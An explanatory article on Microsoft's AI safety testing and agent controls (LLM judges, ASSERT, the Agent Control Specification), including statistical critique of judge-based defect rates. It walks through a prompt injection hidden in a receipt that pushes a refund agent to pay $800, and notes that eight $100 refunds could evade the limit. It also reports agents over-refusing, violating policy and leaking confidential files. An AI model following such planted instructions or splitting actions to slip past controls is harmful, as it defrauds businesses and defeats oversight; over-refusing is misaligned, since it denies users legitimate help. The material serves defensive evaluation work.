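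In their case study, Magooda and colleagues compared three unnamed models. GPT-4 played both the user and the judge.

| Defect | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.37% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Violent content | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Hateful or unfair content | 14.9% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Leaked protected songs | 45.8% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Leaked protected books | 2.75% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
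| Leaked protected news | 9.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Leaked its own guidelines | 79.4% | 51.5% | 53% |

The researchers concluded that Models 2 and 3 leaked less protected material and might suit real products better. Those two did leak less from songs and news, but Model 1 leaked from books at half their rate, so a publisher might have chosen differently. The figures are for models from 2023 and are of little use in judging current ones.

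To check GPT-4's grading, the team had people score 266 answers for groundedness on a scale from 1 to 5 and compared their scores with the model's. The two matched exactly in 60% of cases and came within one point in 80.5%, but two graders picking scores at random would come within one point of each other 52% of the time. The guidelines may explain some of the disagreement, because they reserved 5 for answers that follow from the source and 1 for answers that contradict it, but allowed any score from 1 to 5 for anything the source neither supports nor contradicts, which includes many invented details. The team had also not yet measured how often people agreed with each other, so it had no human agreement rate to compare with the 60%.

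Magooda and colleagues reported other weaknesses. Simulated users may not talk like real ones, especially those from groups whose language the model represents badly. The judge sometimes cited passages that did not exist, and could grade the same conversation differently when run again. The researchers reduced this variation by running the judge five or seven times and taking the majority verdict, though this does not help when the judge makes the same mistake every time. They also warned that a rate of 0% means only that the system passed these particular tests.

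Microsoft later offered customers automated Safety Evaluations on Azure, which it credits to Bird and her team. By June 2026 its platform also had previews of tools that simulate users, grade whole conversations and turn records of real use into test cases, according to Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026). Drawing test cases from real use should make the tests more realistic.

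### ASSERT: from written rules to scores

The 2023 method needed experts to write the templates and guidelines for every harm. ASSERT, an open-source framework that Microsoft released in June 2026, drafts much of this material automatically. Five of the 2023 paper's authors worked on ASSERT. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* explains the process using a trip-planning agent as an example. It does not name Bird as a contributor.

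The developer first specifies in ordinary language that the travel agent must not invent flight prices, exceed the user's budget, stereotype travellers or follow hostile instructions hidden in search results. A model expands this specification into a detailed definition, and then into a taxonomy of permitted and forbidden behaviours. The taxonomy might allow the agent to mention a hotel that is over budget, as long as it says so, but forbid it to put the hotel in the itinerary. Developers and policy experts can correct the taxonomy before testing starts.

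ASSERT next generates test cases, including both ordinary and hostile requests. The developer chooses what varies, such as the type of traveller, the task or the tools available, and the software spreads the cases across these conditions. It then runs the cases and records the agent's tool calls, their results and the steps in between. Without this record, a plausible flight price in the final itinerary would look fine even if the agent had never searched for the flight. Finally, an LLM judge labels each run and cites the rule and the action behind its verdict.

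In Microsoft's example, the agent refused tasks it should have done in two of five scenarios (40% over-refusal) and did things it should have refused in three of the same five (60% policy violation). A single score would have hidden the fact that it was making both kinds of error, and a developer who responded by making the agent more cautious could have made the over-refusal worse. The example is useful for finding faults, but five scenarios are too few to estimate how common they are. Even if the five were a random sample of the agent's work, the result would be consistent with a violation rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

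ASSERT depends on the detailed definition written at the start. Its method for writing that definition comes from *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* by Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026). They compared a single prompt with a process in which one AI agent reviews the literature, others play a panel of experts, and two more draft and criticize the definition. They tested both approaches on hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. Two experts, both co-authors, assessed one concept each.

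For hate-based rhetoric, both AI methods, a single prompt and a more elaborate process, scored 1 out of 5 for clarity, as did a version taken from earlier human research. For empathy, the single prompt scored 4 and the elaborate process scored 1. The main fault was inconsistency. For example, one definition of a target group listed protected characteristics that were missing from the later categories, while migration status appeared in the categories but not in the definition. Only the elaborate process left a record that reviewers could check.

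Agarwal and colleagues called this an initial test and did not examine whether the definitions improve grading. Microsoft's launch announcement nevertheless described the approach as "specifically validated for safety evaluation". An internal study that Microsoft published the same day gives that description more support. It covered five behaviours (social scoring, sycophancy, task adherence, tool-use governance and unsafe health guidance) and three models. ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as an in-house baseline and found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. It also separated strong systems from weak ones more than four times as well, and had about half as many cases on which every model behaved alike.

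These results are promising, particularly the last two, since a test that every model passes cannot help anyone choose between them. But Microsoft gave only ratios, so coverage 1.2 times as high could mean a rise from 80% to 96% or from 20% to 24%. Microsoft also chose the baseline, and no outside group took part in the comparison.

### How a good judge can give a bad estimate

Microsoft also compared ASSERT's judges with people on more than ten behaviours. The judges typically agreed with people in 80–90% of cases, while people agreed with each other in about 90%. This is close to human consistency, but it does not guarantee that the judges' defect rates are accurate.

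Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations are truly bad, and the judge is right 90% of the time on both bad and acceptable ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

As with the email classifier earlier, most of the flags are false, with only 18 of the 116 flagged conversations actually bad. The judge therefore reports a defect rate of 11.6%, when the true rate is 2%. A judge that passed every conversation would be right 98% of the time but would find none of the bad ones. Agreement with people doesn't prove a judge right either, because the people may be wrong. Magooda and colleagues noted that groups with different experiences grade the same text differently.

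Reviewers can check the flagged conversations and clear the 98 false alarms, reducing the count to 18. To find the two bad conversations that the judge passed, they would also have to read some of the other 884. A random sample of 100 of those has only about a one in five chance of including at least one of them.

If a team knows how often its judge errs in each direction, it can correct the estimate without reading everything:

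true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the correction gives (11.6% − 10%) / (90% − 10%), or 2%. But a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the result substantially. If the judge's true rate were 11% and the team assumed 10%, the estimate would be 3.2% instead of 2%. Microsoft's announcement reports overall agreement but does not separate false alarms from missed harms, so outsiders cannot make this correction.

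In their 2023 paper, Magooda and colleagues suggested treating the measured amount of harm as a lower bound on the real amount, but in this example the measured rate is almost six times the real one. They also recommended using defect rates to compare systems. That is sounder, but false alarms can shrink the measured differences. If a second system caused harm in 4% of conversations, twice the rate of the first, the judge would flag 13.2% of them, and the second system would look only slightly worse.

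False alarms matter less when failures are common. If 400 of the 1,000 conversations were bad, the same judge would flag 420, and 360 of them would be bad. An LLM judge is therefore most useful early on, when a system has many faults, and becomes more misleading as the system gets safer. Accuracy also varies with the subject. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that LLM judges work well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but are less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity, where the team uses human experts.

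### Real-world evidence and safety rankings

Correct grading does not help much if the test conversations are unlike real ones. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed benchmarks are poor predictors of how products perform in use, and that red teaming and occasional audits do not make up for this. They cite research showing that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of generative-AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system. They give the 2023 framework as one example of a move towards more interactive tests, but say large gaps remain. Wallach co-wrote both papers, so this criticism comes partly from within Microsoft's programme.

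They draw on older industries for remedies. Drug regulators test medicines before approval and collect reports of side effects afterwards. Such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and led to a warning and different dosage advice for the young men most at risk. Car regulators gradually widened their idea of safety to include pedestrians and cyclists. AI developers could likewise use what goes wrong after release to improve their pre-release tests.

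The travel example limits each conversation to six turns. Bing became confused after 15 or more questions, so a test with that limit would have missed the fault. Microsoft acknowledges that ASSERT's synthetic conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use, that vague specifications produce vague tests, and that judges can be unreliable on subtle distinctions. It says developers should not treat an ASSERT result as a certificate of compliance or a replacement for human review.

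In June 2025 Bird told the Financial Times that Microsoft would add a safety category to the leaderboard its cloud customers use to compare models, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*. The leaderboard already covered quality, cost and throughput, and the new category was meant to build customers' trust, according to Verdict. Bird later told Pioneers of AI that models differ in quality, cost and safety, and that Microsoft gives customers this information so that they can choose.

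The safety leaderboard entered public preview on 20 June 2025. It ranks models by their attack success rate on HarmBench, a public set of prompts that ask for harmful material in seven categories, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. A chart plots safety against quality. Other rankings use ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can recognise toxic statements about 13 minority groups, and WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Liu (2025) conceded in the announcement, *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, that no single open benchmark covers all of safety, and that many are saturated or define their risks poorly.

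Those caveats are hard to see in a ranked list. A model that can correctly classify toxic statements can still generate them. A high WMDP score indicates more dangerous knowledge, but a low one may only reflect little knowledge of any subject. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records would learn almost nothing from HarmBench about invented diagnoses. The leaderboard can help customers rule out a model that readily gives harmful answers, but they still have to test the finished product.

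Microsoft also sells the models it ranks, which gives customers a reason to want outside evidence. Weidinger and colleagues call for investment in institutions that could provide it, and note that one run of a broad benchmark on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours of processor time. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an independent research organisation, published a ranking of four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat their safeguards reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Microsoft has also agreed to let US and British government institutes test its most advanced models before release (ITPro, *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*).

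## Rules and controls for AI agents and the most capable models

Testing before release can show that an agent is likely to misuse a tool, but it cannot stop the agent from doing so once customers are using it. Mistakes also do more harm than they do with a chatbot, because an agent that gets a shop's refund policy wrong would pay out money the shop doesn't owe, rather than just misinform the customer.

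Mehrnoosh Sameki, a Microsoft product manager who later worked on ASSERT and the company's controls for agents, described the new risks in November 2025 in the Microsoft Innovation Podcast's *Agentic AI*. An agent can drift from its task and call prohibited tools. It can also take a prohibited action, such as deleting a database or emailing the whole company, or pass card numbers to an unvetted tool. An attacker can hijack it, often with hidden instructions, and use its permissions. Sameki said one customer's internal agent had answered a question with material that clearly came from confidential meetings. No attacker was involved; the agent had access to too many files.

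Ordinary access rules determine whether a user or program may use a tool at all, but they don't deal well with actions that are safe at one time and dangerous at another. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to post meeting summaries on Slack, a workplace chat service. Once the agent has read a confidential document, the same permission could let it post the contents.

Bird's programme shifted its emphasis towards agents over about three years. In May 2023, at Microsoft's developer conference, Build, Bird discussed the basics of responsible AI and ways to measure generative AI, according to The Women in Tech Show's *Microsoft Build* (2023). A Microsoft profile from March 2025 still focused on testing. By early 2026, she was discussing the risks of agents, among other subjects, on the CAIO Connect Podcast. Sameki's work also moved from fairness tools for classifiers to generative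 AI and then to agents.

### One refund and five checkpoints

Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) at Build on 2 June 2026, in *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026). ACS is an open standard, with accompanying software, for placing checks at fixed points in an agent's work. Microsoft credits it to Bird and her team.

Developers often put an agent's rules in the system message, where the model may ignore them. Rules in the application's code are harder to ignore, but each team writes its own, so a security department can't read them all in one place. With ACS, a company keeps its rules outside the model, in a policy file that sets out which rule applies at which point. Agents built with different software can share the file.

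The announcement names five checkpoints: input, model, state, tool execution and output. Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to $100 by itself and must refer anything larger to an employee. A customer asks for $80 back on a broken kettle and uploads a receipt. The receipt contains a hidden instruction to refund $800.

1. Input. The application submits the message and receipt for checking before the model receives them. A classifier might detect the hidden text, but this time it misses it.
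2. Model. ACS can check everything that goes into the model, and then the model's response before the application acts on it. The model has followed the hidden text and requests a refund of $800.
3. State. The application supplies a record of the session, including whether the customer has proved who they are and what the agent has done so far.
4. Tool execution. A rule compares $800 with the $100 limit and returns "escalate". The application holds the payment and asks an employee, who corrects it to $80. After the payment, another check can remove the customer's card number from the result before the model sees it.
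5. Output. A last check compares the agent's message with the payment record, so that the customer doesn't read that $800 is on its way.

The limit holds even though the hidden text misled the model, because the model isn't involved in comparing the two numbers. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* states that, besides "escalate", ACS can return "allow", "warn", "deny" or "transform", which replaces part of the content. If nobody is available to approve an escalated action, the application must block it.

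The five checkpoints simplify the design. Microsoft's technical account lists eight: when the agent starts, at input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, at output, and when the agent shuts down. State has no checkpoint of its own. The application has to send it with every check because ACS retains no state between checks.

The hidden text could get round this limit by asking for eight refunds of $100. Each one is within the limit, so ACS will approve all eight unless the application keeps a running total and somebody has written a rule about it. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the application must also carry out the verdict. If a developer adds a second refund tool and forgets to connect it to ACS, that tool gets no protection.

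Microsoft calls ACS "deterministic" and "fail-closed". "Deterministic" means that the same inputs give the same verdict, but those inputs can include the output of a classifier or an LLM judge, which can be wrong. "Fail-closed" means that ACS returns "deny" when something breaks, for instance when the policy file refers to a missing field. An action that no rule covers can still be allowed, and the sample policy in Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* allows everything its rules do not mention.

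### Test, add a control, test again

Microsoft recommends that developers run ASSERT to find failures, add ACS controls where the agent failed, and run the same tests again. In August 2026 it published *One requirement, many failure paths*, which gives results from applying this cycle to a demonstration agent for a bank's support staff.

The bank required the agent to verify authorization before reading or changing the records of sensitive customers. ASSERT showed that the agent did this for deposit accounts but not for loans, brokerage accounts or client records. Developers had added those services later without connecting them to the check. Microsoft tested two remedies against the original agent, a stricter prompt and an ACS rule that covered all the services.

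A second test used 120 new cases. In some, users pressured the agent by falsely claiming authority. No fixed field distinguishes these requests from genuine ones, so the ACS control was a classifier.

| Test | Version of the agent | Broke the rule | Mishandled legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Original | 8% | 0% |
| Authorization | Stricter prompt | 6% | 0% |
| Authorization | ACS rule | 0% | 0% |
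| False authority | Original | Above 0% | 27% |
| False authority | Stricter prompt | 0% | 47% |
| False authority | ACS classifier | 0% | 27% |

The first result is good evidence that a fixed rule can close a gap of this kind, but the test had only 72 prompts. If the percentages cover all 72, the agent failed six times with the original prompt and four times with the stricter one, a difference that could easily be chance. The ACS rule also depends on correct labels. Microsoft's published version treats a record with no risk label as ordinary, so it would not protect a sensitive customer whose label is missing.

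In the second test, ACS stopped the observed violations, and the agent mishandled 27% of legitimate requests, the same share as the original agent. The stricter prompt made it refuse or mishandle far more. Microsoft writes that ACS "improved" this figure, which is true only in comparison with the stricter prompt, and an agent that mishandles 27% of legitimate requests is still a poor product. The company says that its synthetic cases illustrate the method and do not show how often such failures happen in real use.

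The statements from partners are much weaker evidence. IBM says that ACS has helped it build agents that are "secure, governed, and transparently compliant", and KPMG says that its private trial reduced risk, but neither company gives a measurement. Zscaler's endorsement describes its own security products and doesn't mention ACS. Aviatrix, a security company that also tried ACS privately, says more usefully that a shared standard is only as strong as the layer that enforces it. Aviatrix has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such a layer, but the refund example supports the claim.

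Companies also need a way to stop an agent. Sameki described a Microsoft control panel that lists a company's agents and gives each one an identity that an administrator can use to suspend it. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* that in October 2026 Microsoft announced features that rate each agent's risk and can block its changes, shut it down or require a person to intervene.

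### The Responsible AI Standard

Many of the rules behind such controls in Microsoft's own products come from its Responsible AI Standard. The company wrote the first version in 2019, based on its AI principles, and revised it in 2022. The 2022 version had 17 goals under six principles: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. It required teams to assess a system's likely effects on people early in its development. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and guidance on subjects such as memory and agents over the next two years.

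Microsoft redesigned the Standard in 2026, with contributions from more than 80 employees in over 30 teams, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The Standard now has separate requirements for models, for the platform services on which developers build, and for finished applications. Each category has core requirements that apply to everything in it, plus scenario requirements for certain cases, such as agents, frontier models (the most capable ones) or emotionally sensitive conversations. A new chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft buys from other companies and deploys.

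If Microsoft built the refund agent itself, one team would have to meet the model requirements, another the platform requirements, and a third the requirements for both the application and the agent scenario. Microsoft could revise the agent scenario without rewriting the whole Standard. But each team might meet its own requirements and the combined system could still fail, as when the bank's later services bypassed a working check. Microsoft acknowledges that assessing models individually is less effective at catching problems that arise when systems interact.

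Products also need a Sensitive Use review if they could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant injury, or restrict human rights. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, went through such a review before its general release in June 2026. The agent asks for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. This exception makes it more convenient, but increases the risk from loosely worded instructions.

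Microsoft has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the most capable models, which it first published in February 2025. The framework covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft tests for these capabilities, rates the risk and requires further review before it deploys a high-risk model. It also promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce.

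In an early 2026 update, Microsoft clarified how it tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control. It says the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", so outsiders mainly learn more about existing practice.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) says the company applies some of its strictest measures to systems with the strongest cyber capabilities. Microsoft says it wants advances in AI to favour defenders. This is difficult because a model that finds a flaw for the software's owner can find the same flaw for an attacker, so much depends on who gets access and how quickly owners fix the flaws. The announcement does not list the stricter measures, so they are hard to judge.

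### Disclosure and independence

Microsoft has published three annual transparency reports. The first, in 2024, described the company's procedures and reported that it had released 30 responsible-AI tools in 2023. The second reported 67 red-team operations in 2024. The third reported more than 100 in 2025, along with nearly 2,500 reviews of generative-AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft has also carried out roughly 1,900 Sensitive Use reviews since 2019. More than 450 of them took place in those same 12 months, and over 30% of that year's reviews concerned agents or similar autonomous systems.

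These figures show that the programme is large and increasingly focused on agents, but not how strict it is. The 2026 report's chapter on releases does not state how many products reviewers rejected, delayed or changed. It says that Cowork's tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks, but gives neither a rate nor the basis for comparison. For an image model, staff examined more than 2,000 pictures and found "only a very small number" potentially harmful. The difference between two such pictures and 40 would matter for a product that makes millions.

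The report discloses more about incidents. In 2025 Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Outside researchers also found that attackers could use Copilot to access files without leaving a trace in the audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in other logs, found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the flaw. Customers could not use the audit log to check for harm themselves because the relevant entries were missing.

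Over the past year, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological weapons. This gives the company independent expertise, but the public can use it only if the results are published.

The sharpest criticism of the programme's independence came in March 2023, when the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had dissolved its Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganization in October 2022 left around seven. Microsoft cut the remaining members during wider layoffs, shortly after it released Bing Chat. Platformer also obtained a recording in which an executive told the team that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were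 pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers.

Microsoft replied that it remained committed to responsible AI. It kept its Office of Responsible AI and said that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in product teams.

Adding staff helps answer the charge that Microsoft stopped caring, but not the question of whether those staff are independent. People inside a product team can build safeguards early, as Bird's engineers do, and may achieve more than a separate group whose advice others can ignore. But they also work for managers who want to release the product. Scott now co-leads Microsoft's Responsible AI Council with the company's president, Brad Smith. Their leadership gives the council real power, but the executive described Scott as one of the people pressing for speed. Microsoft's AI leaders also regularly brief a board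 committee, and the company has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

Customers could provide some outside pressure. Bird said in December 2025 that they were demanding responsible development (Axios, *AI customers demand responsible development, Microsoft exec says*, 2025). That gives Microsoft a commercial reason to keep investing in safeguards, but mainly against the risks that worry paying customers. People harmed by other people's use of the technology have less influence.

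### Bird's wider views and the model's own conduct

In December 2024 Bird argued that AI should augment people's abilities, not replicate them, according to the Financial Times' *Microsoft’s Sarah Bird* (2024). She was enthusiastic about generative AI because it understands ordinary language and could become a "bridge" to other complex systems. But she thought core pieces of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) were still missing. The newspaper wrote in its introduction, which OODA Loop's *Microsoft’s Sarah Bird* reproduces, that AI struggled with basic concepts such as the physical world.

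Progress since then has made that example much less convincing. In March 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, AI models that control robots from instructions in ordinary language. Abstract reasoning has advanced too. In July 2025 experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI also does longer tasks by itself. According to Microsoft, by 2026 its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, could analyse a whole codebase, change several files, run tests and propose fixes.

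Bird's claim was reasonable in 2024 and may still be partly right, since a robot can succeed at particular tasks without a general grasp of the physical world, but planners can no longer safely rely on it. Her view that AI should augment people is about what developers should build, so new capabilities cannot refute it. They make it more pressing, because companies now have more opportunities to replace people.

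When discussing in early 2026 whether developers should release powerful models openly, Bird called an open ecosystem, in which anyone can contribute and inspect the work, "really important", according to Mukherjee. But she said that developers should offer powerful technology "in a more controlled way". Her team's record fits this position. Fairlearn, ASSERT and ACS are all open source, and publishing a tool for checking agents carries much less risk than publishing a model that can attack computer networks.

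The way ACS works also supports her caution. Its controls depend on whoever runs the application, so a criminal with a copy of a powerful model could leave them out. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can enforce limits and withdraw access, but outsiders can inspect less. Microsoft sells access to models, so it benefits commercially from the arrangement Bird recommends.

In September 2026 Microsoft AI, the division led by Mustafa Suleyman, opened a public consultation on its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets out how the models it develops should behave. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft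 in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Bird's team assumes that a model may misbehave and builds controls around it. The controls can work with any company's model, but only where somebody has foreseen the problem and written a rule. Microsoft's code of conduct could help in situations that nobody foresaw, but it covers only the company's own models, and training makes good behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. With the eight $100 refunds, a shop with no rule about running totals would have to rely on the model to detect that the refunds together evaded the limit. If the model followed the hidden text anyway, the shop would need such a rule to stop the refunds.
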